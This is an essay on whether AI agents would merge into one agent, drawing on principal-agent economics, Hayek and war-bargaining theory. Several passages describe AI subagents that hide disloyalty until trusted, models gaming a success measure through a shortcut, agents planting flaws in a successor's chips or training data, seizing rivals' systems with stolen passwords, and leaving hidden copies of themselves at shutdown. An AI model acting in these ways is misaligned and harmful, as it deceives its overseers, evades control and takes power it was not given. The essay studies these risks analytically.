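Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined groups whose members produce something together. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the result that, under certain conditions, no way of dividing the output gets everyone to choose the efficient level of effort. The conditions are that the team has at least two members, who can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort. More effort always produces more output, with diminishing returns. Each member cares only about their own pay and the cost of their own effort, and the members divide the whole output among themselves.

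Suppose each member of a team of ten works at the efficient level, where the last bit of effort costs the member about as much as it adds to output, say $100. If one member skips it, output falls by $100, but nobody knows who is responsible. To deter everyone from shirking, the team would have to cut each member's pay by about $100, or $1,000 in total. But it has only $100 less to share out, so it cannot punish everyone enough.

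The team can avoid this problem if it is willing to leave some output undistributed. Each member could receive a bonus that more than compensates for their effort if the team reaches the efficient output, and nothing if it falls short. Somebody has to keep or destroy the money when the team misses the target, and Holmstrom saw this as an important role for an outside owner. A merged agent that owns everything could play that role. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the scheme becomes less reliable if workers dislike risk.

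Measuring more kinds of output helps too. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, an efficient scheme that pays out everything generally exists if the number of separate output measures exceeds the total number of choices the members control, divided by one less than the number of members. For ten members who each choose only how hard to work, the threshold is 10/9, so two measures are enough. If each member makes five separate choices, the team needs six measures. A supervisor with detailed records of its subagents' work might well have that many.

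Shared values remove the difficulty more directly. A team has to divide its money, so each member usually receives only part of what their effort adds. But if every member cares about total output for its own sake, each values the whole gain, just as ten subagents can all place full value on the same additional paperclip.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Malenfant tested whether language models behave like Holmstrom's workers. A model could collect a small reward for itself or buy information about a hazard that threatened its partner. In the version that isolated the incentive, helping benefited the model only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the price of the information. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was slightly below this threshold and always helped when it was slightly above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping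 left it worse off, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs. But in the full game, Fable 5 bought the information in only about a quarter of episodes, and its teams never succeeded. Models therefore differ in how readily they free ride, and the same model can behave quite differently in another version of the task.

### Dai's reply: copies have no reason to lie

Dai argued in 2019 that advanced AI would remove most of what keeps companies small. Large companies benefit from spreading fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies that merge can stop charging each other inflated prices. Suppose one monopolist sells a part to another, which uses it to make a finished product, and neither has any other costs. If customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, the first company charges 50 for the part and the second charges 75 for the product. They sell 25 units and earn 1,875 between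 them. A merged company would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, so both owners and customers would gain.

In human companies, the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number and eventually cancels out such gains. Dai attributes most of this cost to differences in values, which lead people to conceal information, guard against one another and pay for audits. Copies of one AI would have the same values, or at least much more similar values than different humans do. Lying to one another would only harm their shared goal, so they could get whatever information they needed by asking. They would not need an explicit utility function to share a goal, since they could all be trying to do what one particular person wants. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AI should not control everything.

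A commenter on Dai's post noted that Bostrom had made much the same argument in his book *Superintelligence*. An AI's modules need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole system, so the AI could avoid many of the problems of running a large organization. Bostrom calls this "having perfectly loyal parts". Such a system would also keep secrets more easily, because it would have no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

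The argument works if the copies have the same goal, but running the same program does not guarantee that. Two copies of an AI whose main goal is to keep itself running, or to collect its own reward, can still compete for the same computer. To be shared, the goal has to call for the same state of the world whichever copy pursues it. The compromise utility function in Dai's merger can meet this condition, provided the builders manage to give the new agent that goal and not one that only resembles it.

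### One head, many divisions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Dai's post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling but thought it left out how hard it is to share information. In the large companies where he had worked, the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, though he did not feel at odds with its aims. He thought explaining the full plan to everyone might take too much effort even if they were all loyal.

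Dai thought that difficulties in communication were a much smaller problem than conflicting values. He also borrowed Hanson's answer that a company with loyal managers could run each division like a separate business, under a head who "looks for rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities". The divisions would need no more information from headquarters than independent companies need from one another, so joining them could hardly leave them worse off. If this is right, difficulties in communication alone give separate agents no reason to stay apart.

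Shah replied that divisions of one company no longer compete with outside firms and survive or fail together, so the company loses the chance to learn which approaches work. Dai answered that each division could still keep its own accounts, and the company's head could close one that lost money unless it benefited the rest of the company enough to offset the loss, which he admitted might be tricky to judge. Shah had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, leaving the head with no alternative supplier, but he was not sure this would happen. Separate accounts show the head that a division is losing money, but without a rival in the same field, they provide little evidence of how much better another division could do.

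By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims cause most of the waste in large firms. Dai said he still had some doubt. Hanson had written that many factors besides shared values influence coordination, but Dai could not find where Hanson had listed them, and Hanson had not answered when Dai asked.

They also disagreed about whether greater efficiency would lead to central control. Dai expected some countries to put their whole economy under one AI and outgrow the others. He noted that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to pull ahead, though he also took this as a warning about predicting the future from theory. Shah agreed that military rivalry would create pressure to centralize. He pointed out that without such rivalry, a less efficient country does not go out of business, so nothing forces it to copy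 the leader. Laws against monopolies could also block profitable mergers between companies.

### Specialized parts and local measures of success

Shah doubted that the argument applied to a collection of AI services, each optimized for a particular task, which was how the researcher Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to develop. Shah thought such services would probably have principal–agent problems with one another. Dai agreed, and saw this as another reason competition would favor one general AI over a collection of specialists.

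But a general AI would need specialists too. In a later comment, Dai compared his proposal with Shulman's superorganisms. If a group of emulations gives each job to whoever does it best, it ends up with people who have different values. Dai thought that each copy of an AI could specialize and would "probably" still share the aims of the whole. This seems plausible if a copy specializes by reading different documents and keeping its own notes. It is less certain if developers retrain the copy for its job, because narrow training can change much more than the skill it targets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a language model that developers had trained to put security flaws into computer code. After this training, but not before it, the model advised a user who was having trouble with their spouse to hire an assassin.

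Hadfield and Koh agree with much of Dai's case. They write that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to human firms but not to AI, since developers can design agents that do not shirk and exchange information almost instantly. They also describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few very large ones. But developers cannot be sure what an AI agent is really optimizing, and agents may cheat in ways people cannot detect.

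The usual way of training subagents makes this worse. A compromise goal for the whole world is hard to measure in one office, so developers would probably train each subagent on something local, such as the number of customers served (Hadfield and Koh's example of a narrow goal). A subagent trained this way may rush customers or turn difficult ones away. Human employees often fill gaps in their instructions with shared norms about what the job is for, but Hadfield and Koh consider it an open problem to build AI agents that can do this.

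Even a measure of the whole team's success can mislead. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score. It raised the team success of the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying to discover hazards. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Anyone who saw only the original scores would have thought the agents were warning each other as intended.

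A merged agent could look for such shortcuts by varying the conditions, as Malenfant did, and retrain the subagents that used them. This is still supervision, and it takes more work as the number of different jobs grows. The loyal-copies argument is therefore stronger for identical copies that need little retraining than for an economy full of specialists.

### Parts inherited from former rivals

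Both sides can watch the new agent being built, but they would probably also hand over subagents that already run factories, networks and laboratories. Each side trained its subagents to serve its old goal, so a subagent could behave well until the new agent trusts it and then work for its former owner. Rauba and colleagues classify this as adverse selection, because the subagent hides what kind of agent it is before it receives any power. They recommend better screening, and Shulman's methods for testing loyalty would be one way to screen.

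The new head could also delete all the inherited subagents and replace them with copies of itself. It would then have to train the replacements, and it would lose any of the subagents' knowledge that it could not extract and verify. This would add to the one-time burden of merging, but agents with very long horizons might gladly accept that burden. Inherited subagents would be a lasting obstacle only if their skills were both essential and impossible to separate from their old goals.

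If the head keeps the inherited subagents, it has to manage workers who have their own aims and nowhere else to go. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (Holmstrom, 1999) argues that the right to leave is one reason a single firm cannot manage all trade. Workers and suppliers who can go elsewhere have some protection against a boss who abuses power, and the threat of leaving gives both sides better incentives. That protection disappears once every rival has joined the merger. Loyal copies would not need it, but inherited subagents might, and they could resist the merger if they expect to lose it.

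Hanson is less worried about disloyal agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued that economic research on agency failures does not support the fear, raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that AI systems seeking influence could eventually take control from humans. Critics answered that this research assumes courts or competitors can punish agents that cheat. A merged agent without rivals would have no outside courts and would have to police its parts itself.

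Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that the economic findings do not transfer easily to AI. Economists rarely model agents that are more intelligent than their principals, and their results can change with small changes in a model's assumptions. The gap in intelligence would matter less inside a merged system, whose head could be at least as capable as its parts. The sensitivity to assumptions still matters, including for the case against merging, because Williamson and Holmstrom derived their limits for workers who garble messages or care about their own pay and effort.

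## The cost of central control when all parts share a goal

Even if every subagent in a merged agent pursued the agreed goal, the merged agent would still have to get the right information to the right place in time. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the US invasion of Grenada in the 1980s. Marines held one side of the island and the army held the other, but their radios were incompatible. An army officer who needed to reach the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg, back in the United States.

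Many problems of this kind would remain under a dictator. A small company that makes doilies may have plenty of potential customers and no way to find them, and a biologist may not know that econometricians already have a method for analyzing her data. One commenter on the essay objected that people often fail to share information because of mistrust and conflicting aims. This is a fair objection for human organizations, but loyal subagents would have only the information problem left.

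Such problems are a good reason to let many parts of a system make their own decisions, but not a reason for the parts to have different goals. A merged agent could leave almost every decision to local subagents and still be one agent. *AGIs as collectives*, another online essay, similarly argues that developers would want to run many copies of even a single AI, and that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating agents as one AI.

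Dai replied to Shah that one head can let loyal divisions run themselves, and he meant this to apply to all "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences". If he is right, the drawbacks of central control are an argument against merging only where a merged agent could not avoid them by delegating.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The classic argument against central control comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about economic planning. Hayek thought planners underrated knowledge that experts cannot write down as general rules. For example, a shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone else knows that a certain machine is idle this week. These facts change constantly, and statistics lose them by lumping together items that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that a planner has to leave many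 decisions to the "man on the spot".

The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and in a market prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Tin users then cut back or switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of the substitutes. Almost none of these users need to know that a mine has closed.

Hayek thought that even a single mind would need something like prices. Even if it had all the data about a small economy, it could not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting how much it contributes to the plan, and adjust a few quantities at a time. A merged agent could do this by charging its own divisions for resources such as tin. Loyal divisions would then cut back wherever tin did the least good, much as separate firms do. Hayek's argument therefore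 strongly supports prices and local decisions, but a merged agent could have both.

Hayek also wrote that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them, and this knowledge is harder to reproduce centrally. That hardly matters to an agent that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in fixed proportions. But an agent whose compromise goal includes the wishes of billions of people would have to keep finding out what they want. One way is to let them choose and pay for things, so the agent could end up running something that looks like a market economy.

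A center that had all the data would still have to do the calculating. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where computation happens. The information behind a collective decision is almost always spread through a population, while the computation can happen in one place, in many, or anywhere in between. Many economists have held that markets find efficient allocations that no center could feasibly compute.

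A recent simulation offers only weak evidence for central control. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The average welfare loss was 0.10 under the planner, 0.31 under an ordinary market, and 0.27 under a market with extra arbitrage and hedging. However, the planner used a table of which industries need which inputs, and the market firms did not. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors also had no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not establish that planning is better.

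### A model of who should own what

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig give Hayek's problem a mathematical form. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run its cafés. The parties first choose whether headquarters owns all the cafés (central ownership) or each manager owns one (decentralized ownership). Each party then makes an investment that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat.

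Finally, the parties divide the income according to the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined the group. A manager who owns a café could earn something without headquarters, which raises the manager's share of the income and therefore the incentive to invest.

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more an investment yields when headquarters directs the assets together. Local autonomy α, which runs from 0 to 1, is what an investment yields when the manager works alone, as a fraction of what it yields when the manager works with headquarters on that one asset. With two managers, central ownership creates more total value whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.5, λ must be above 2.5. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any λ above 1 is enough.

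Hayek's problem arises when each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge. If that knowledge cannot be transferred, headquarters gains nothing from owning the buildings, and its ownership gives the managers less reason to invest, so decentralized ownership is always better. But if AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can acquire it together with the café, and the first condition applies again. AI can also transfer headquarters' knowledge to the managers, who may then be able to do without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralization to prevail where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

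Headquarters may also have more information than it can handle. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can process only K of their assets. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

The formula comes from adding up the managers' incentives. With ten managers, the Shapley value gives a weight of about 0.41 to what a manager's investment yields together with headquarters and 0.5 to what it yields alone. If α is 0.5, each independent manager has an incentive of 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66, or about 6.6 for all ten. Under central ownership, each asset that headquarters can process contributes 0.41λ. Five such assets contribute about 2.05λ, which exceeds 6.6 when λ is above roughly 3.2. If headquarters can process all ten, the threshold drops to about 1.6.

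This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out headquarters' own investment. Even when the multiplier λ is below the threshold, as it is at 1.3 with all ten assets processed, central ownership could still be better than keeping the managers independent if headquarters' investment were valuable enough.

The threshold of 3.2 also depends on the strict assumption that a café contributes nothing to the managers' combined incentives if headquarters owns it but cannot process it. If headquarters could instead let such a café work with it as before, without the benefit of wider coordination, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 2.2. Dai's argument relies on this option of leaving a division alone, which makes central ownership considerably more attractive.

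Loyalty changes the result even more. Managers in the model invest less under central ownership because they have less to fall back on when the parties divide the income. Subagents that cared only about total income would invest just as much whoever owned the assets. Even the result about knowledge that cannot be transferred depends on these selfish incentives, so it would not carry over to a fully loyal system. The limit on processing would still apply, because headquarters can improve only the decisions it has time to examine.

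That limit makes a merger less valuable but not harmful. Perfect coordination might save two agents 10 units a year, for example. If their joint successor could examine only a tenth of the relevant decisions, it might still save about 1 unit a year.

### Why Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect more centralization

AI can make knowledge easier to transfer and increase the capacity to process it. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now learn this from its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. When they wrote, AI models could already take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search much larger collections for relevant material.

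In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The managers' job was to carry out the plan. This shows that a center can take over some decisions that seem to need local judgment, though selling cookies is a fairly predictable business.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several exceptions. Machines may remain poor at handling rare situations or at skills such as reading facial expressions, and laws may require human decision-makers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider an economy in which AIs make every decision, where two of their reasons for decentralization would still apply.

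Central control is slow because signals take time to travel. Trading programs and military drones may have to react within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth. The delay would be far longer for an agent spread across several stars. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a subagent there would wait over eight years for an answer to any question and would have to make nearly all of its own decisions.

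A distant part would not need its own goal, however. Two separate agents would face the same delay whenever they negotiated or checked each other's compliance with an agreement. A shared goal may even be more useful at such distances, because the parts can often predict one another's choices without asking.

The other reason is that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list everything that might happen and fast-moving AIs create new possibilities. AI agents may therefore need the right to act when something unforeseen occurs. A merged agent can give loyal subagents that right without giving them separate interests. Gaps in contracts between separate agents lead to disputes, one of the problems a merger is supposed to remove.

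On balance, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect transformative AI to bring "significantly more centralization of decision-making". They expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if machines communicate and process information far faster than today. They acknowledge that the transition could be long and uneven, since local decisions are especially useful in turbulent times.

### Would a market of specialists stay plural?

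*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task people routinely do, may instead first appear as a network of agents with narrower skills. For example, an agent writing a financial report might ask a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze the trends, then combine the results. General intelligence would be a "state of affairs" in the network, and no single agent would have it.

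Their main economic argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a top model costs $1 per task and makes a mistake 1% of the time, while a specialist model costs $0.02 and makes a mistake 3% of the time. If each mistake costs $5, the average total cost per task is $0.17 with the specialist and $1.05 with the top model. If each mistake costs $1,000, the top model is cheaper, at $11 against about $30. Both models would continue to sell because customers have different needs.

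A merged agent would face the same costs and could respond in the same way, using thousands of cheap specialists and saving the expensive model for difficult work, much as a delivery company owns both vans and trucks. The price argument gives a reason to expect many models, but not many owners or goals. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents may be copies of one base model, and that a coordinator could in principle communicate directly with all of them. Both would make it easier to run the specialists as one system. They leave open which forms of organization will arise.

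Shah and Dai had discussed Drexler's picture of many task-specific AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the assumption that a system of highly intelligent agents must act as a single agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents can end up with results that are worse for everyone than some alternative. A client may also want the services to disagree, for instance by having one propose a plan and another criticize it. And a client who is unhappy with one agent can turn to its competitor, which is impossible if they are all really one agent.

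These points show that many services need not turn into one agent by default. But Dai's argument concerns agents that choose to merge because they expect to gain. A translation service whose task ends once it has translated a text has no reason to merge. If most advanced AI were like that, few AI agents would have anything to merge, although the people or organizations using the services could still combine their resources.

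It is less clear that AI will stay this narrow. Drexler argued that making a system efficient would mean removing abilities it does not need for its task, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. An efficient translation system, he wrote, would never plan a vehicle's path. General language models can now do both, so broad ability has turned out to take fewer extra resources than this comparison suggests.

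Hadfield and Koh describe an economy of many AI agents, but most of their arguments about firm size are reasons to expect larger firms. AI agents generate training data as they work, and a firm can copy any improvement to all its other agents. Skills learned in one industry may also carry over to another, which gives the firm a reason to expand. A huge number of agents could therefore have only a few owners.

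### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes the copying of knowledge much further. He imagines a version of Google run by an AI counterpart of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review code, answer customers and negotiate deals. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn. The copies exchange internal representations directly, so they lose almost no information. The firm can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

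If this is right, Hayek's person on the spot becomes a copy of the planner, and what it knows can soon be available anywhere. Patel still expects the copies to specialize in complex skills, which take up a lot of a model's capacity, but to share most factual knowledge, which takes up little. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly correct.

Perfect copying would not remove the limit on how much the center can process. Suppose a million copies each send the center a one-page summary every hour, and the center can consider 2,000 pages at once. It can read everything in 500 passes. But an opportunity may be visible only when two particular pages are read together. If the center sorts the pages into 1,000 batches and reads every pair of batches together, it needs 499,500 passes. With ten times as many pages, it would need about a hundred times as many passes. Better search would reduce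 the work. The center could also ignore most of the pairs and do no worse than separate firms, which don't compare everything either.

According to a footnote to the essay, the firm may not want its copies to share everything in raw form, because putting something into words forces the sender to compress it into a useful insight.

Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's, but he doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. They are slow but hard to fake. Without such a measure, a very large firm may spend years improving something that nobody wants.

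How much this matters depends on the goal. An agent that wants paperclips can judge a factory by counting the paperclips it makes, without needing customers. An agent that wants to serve people would find it harder to tell how well it was doing if they had no other supplier to turn to. It could recover some of that information by letting its own divisions compete for the same customers.

### Losing independent trials

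Separate agents also try different things. Suppose a problem has many possible solutions, each with a 30% chance of working. If ten agents each try a different one and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Ten copies that all choose the same solution because they reason identically have a 30% chance. Variety is especially valuable in research because once one agent succeeds, the others can often copy the result.

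A merged agent that understood this could assign its copies to different approaches, or train some of them differently. But the same head would decide which approaches to try. If it wrongly considered an idea hopeless, nobody would try it, whereas a separate agent that believed in the idea could spend its own resources on it. Shah, who raised the loss of competition between divisions in his exchange with Dai, guessed that the effect was small.

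Hanson's post *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, from which Dai took the idea of independent divisions, gives a reason to take such losses seriously. Hanson imagines a company that pays each division's manager for results and lets investors buy stock tied to a single division. In theory, it should do at least as well as a dozen separate firms, yet data on profits suggest that the largest firms are usually too big. Something evidently prevents real companies from leaving their divisions alone. Loyal AIs could avoid the problem if it comes from office politics or self-interested managers, but they might not if it comes from the head's habit of overruling ideas that look wrong from the center.

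Staying separate doesn't guarantee independent trials either. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same AI may make the same mistakes within and across firms, so the errors would not cancel out. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A hundred competing firms that all relied on one model could have less variety than a single owner that trained a hundred different models.

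## The risk of betrayal while a merger is carried out

Even if a merged agent would work well, its founders would first have to hand over everything they own. During the handover, each could try to take the other's share and keep its own. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem among states, which also pass up deals that would leave all of them better off.

### Why good deals fail

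Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states would ever fight. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. In Fearon's view, private information and commitment problems are the two convincing reasons why states might still fail to agree on one.

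States have private information about their own strength and a reason to exaggerate it when they bargain. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army would fight, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about this. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have made winning harder.

A commitment problem arises when one side will later have reason to break a deal and cannot bind itself now. Fearon's example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger can't do this because the betrayal would kill him.

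In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, another participant suggested that war happens only when the two sides don't both know who would win. Dai replied that this assumes they can enforce agreements. Suppose both know that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Instead of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. B's chances would be the same as in a war, and each country would save $1 trillion. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll, which raises its total chance of taking over B to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B could instead surrender if A compensated it for the 10% chance it gives up, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

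B may therefore prefer to fight at once. Agreeing to the roll saves B $0.9 trillion on average, because B still has to pay for a war one time in ten, but it also raises B's risk of conquest by 9 percentage points. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, the extra risk outweighs the savings.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how general Dai's point is. Both sides in any costly war would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction, even if they were fighting over something they could not divide. Fearon had treated such indivisibility as a possible third cause of war. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the lottery's result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which has little to offer if the loser can still go to court.

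A completed merger would solve the problem in Dai's example. A could not attack after losing the roll, because A would no longer exist and its weapons would belong to an agent that cares about both goals. Until the merger was complete, however, the parties would have to rely on each other's promises.

### When power shifts too fast

Powell also gives a condition under which agreement becomes impossible even though both sides know everything relevant. Let V be the present value of everything A and B have to divide, now and in the future. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each could secure by fighting at time t, and let δ be the value today of one unit received in the next period. If A is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

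δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the improvement in A's fighting position from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus, which is what remains after A and B each receive as much as they could get by fighting. To keep the peace today, A has to offer B at least M_B(t). It can give B all of today's benefits and promise more later. But B knows that a stronger A will refuse any deal worth less to A than M_A(t+1), so B will not believe promises that would leave A with less than that. If the most A can credibly offer is less than B could get by fighting, B attacks before A grows stronger.

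The condition becomes simpler if both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the resources. B then attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Suppose A's chance is about to rise from 50% to 80%. By fighting now, B can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original resources. If B waits, A will be able to expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% from fighting, which leaves at most 36% for B. So B attacks, although both would do better with a permanent equal split. If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, B could get up to 44% by waiting, and there would be no war.

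The same threshold applies to surprise attacks. An agent that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Powell treats this as another shift in power. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, no peaceful deal will hold when striking first rather than second raises an agent's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first causes many wars by itself, since even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

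For AI agents, the threshold depends on how much damage a takeover would do. If a fight would destroy half of all resources, d/(1 − d) equals 1, and no change in the odds could make war inevitable in this model. But if an agent could take over its rival's computers with stolen passwords and destroy only 1% of the resources, a shift of just over one percentage point in the odds would be enough. AIs that can capture each other's assets intact may therefore have a worse commitment problem than states with nuclear weapons.

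AI agents may also grow stronger very quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. An early merger could help by fixing the weights before either side becomes much stronger. But if the merger takes a year and one side can double its strength in a month, that side can demand new terms halfway through.

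### What each party could do at each stage

The kind of merger Dai proposes can be divided into five stages: disclosure, inspection, construction of the successor, transfer of resources and shutdown of the originals.

**Disclosure.** The parties have to reveal something about their strength to agree on fair weights. Each could exaggerate its strength to get a higher weight, or hide assets to keep a reserve. Each could also copy the other's plans and designs, which it would still have if the talks failed. There is nothing new to seize yet, but a party may learn where to attack. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that the United States might struggle to prove, without making its forces more vulnerable, that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing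 anything else, might one day help.

**Inspection.** If the parties examine each other's code, either could copy valuable methods or use weaknesses it finds to seize control of the other's systems. Either could also show a harmless program and hide the one it really runs. Secure hardware solves only part of this problem. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that hides a user's data from the computer's owner and proves which code is running. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), two rivals can use an enclave to find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, if they agree beforehand on public code for the comparison. This does not work when each side has to contribute secret code.

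Inspecting a superintelligence may also fail to show how it will behave. *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* points out that its "source code" is likely to be a neural network, and that proving anything about the network's behavior may take too much computation. A reply questioned whether this would still be true of much later superintelligences. Dai's plan avoids part of the difficulty because the parties check only the new agent and can keep their own code secret.

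While the successor is being built, one party could seize the building site or copy the design and build a second version that serves only its own goal. It could also hide a flaw in the successor's chips or training data that will later favor its goal. If the other side notices in time, it loses only what it has invested in the project. An undetected flaw is far more dangerous, because the victim then completes the merger voluntarily and hands everything to an agent that works for its rival.

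**Transfer** has the widest defection window, a stage when a party could gain more by seizing what the others have handed over than by completing the merger. Before the successor is firmly in control, a party could seize factories or weapons that another has given up. It could also hold back undisclosed assets or keep copies of the passwords and control software for assets it has transferred. Handing over a factory also achieves little if the subagents running it still obey their old owner.

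The second agent to shut down could seize whatever the other no longer guards. Either could also leave behind a hidden copy of itself.

### Moving in small steps

The parties could limit the risk by transferring their resources a little at a time. In a hypothetical example, two agents own 100 units each, and each will gain 10 units when the merger is complete. They take turns handing over their units in k equal installments. If one quits partway, it can keep the other's latest installment, but each gets back everything else it has handed over.

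Cheating brings 100/k units, and finishing brings 10. With ten steps, the two are equal. With eleven, an installment is worth about 9.1 units, so each agent does better by continuing. This is true even at the last step, because the gain arrives only when the merger is complete. More generally, if one side's resources count as 1 and it gains g from the merger, defection is unattractive when

1/k < g.

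A gain of 0.1 requires more than ten steps, and a gain of 0.01 requires more than a hundred.

Each step may also have a cost, say 0.2 units per agent for moving and checking the goods. An agent that cheats at the start avoids all these costs, so 100/k now has to be less than 10 − 0.2k, which takes 14 steps. If each step costs 0.25 units or more, no number of steps works, because too much is at risk in each step when there are few, and the costs use up the gain when there are many. Sandholm and Wang, in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, studied safe exchange more generally and found that their results also depend on transfer costs and the cost of defecting, among other details.

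A bigger problem is that agents also use their resources to fight. Suppose B's seventh installment includes the codes for its missile defenses. With these codes, A could defeat B and take everything B owns. A could then gain up to 100 units by betraying B, rather than 9, which is ten times what it would gain from the merger. Dividing B's other assets into smaller installments would not help, because A either has working codes or it doesn't.

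Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides had wanted to avoid. Fearon adds that this difficulty can cause war only if even the smallest possible transfer makes a sudden, large difference to one side's chances of winning.

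The jump needed to ensure a war again depends on the damage from fighting. In Powell's version of the model, the threshold is the same as before, d/(1 − d). He considers jumps of that size less plausible for territory, where even a mountain pass or river usually matters less. They seem more plausible for software, since one password may control a whole network.

Small steps can go wrong even without such a jump. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which a state gives up territory in small pieces, each of which makes its rival slightly stronger. The two never fight, but the rival keeps demanding more, each time as much as the state will give up rather than go to war. In a merger, an agent that got ahead during the transfer could likewise demand better weights at every step. A partner that expected this might refuse to start the merger.

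To prevent this, the agents could pair their installments so that the balance of power hardly changes. European great powers did something similar when they let rivals make matching gains after one of them won territory. But the agents would have to agree on the military value of very different things, such as a chip factory and a satellite network.

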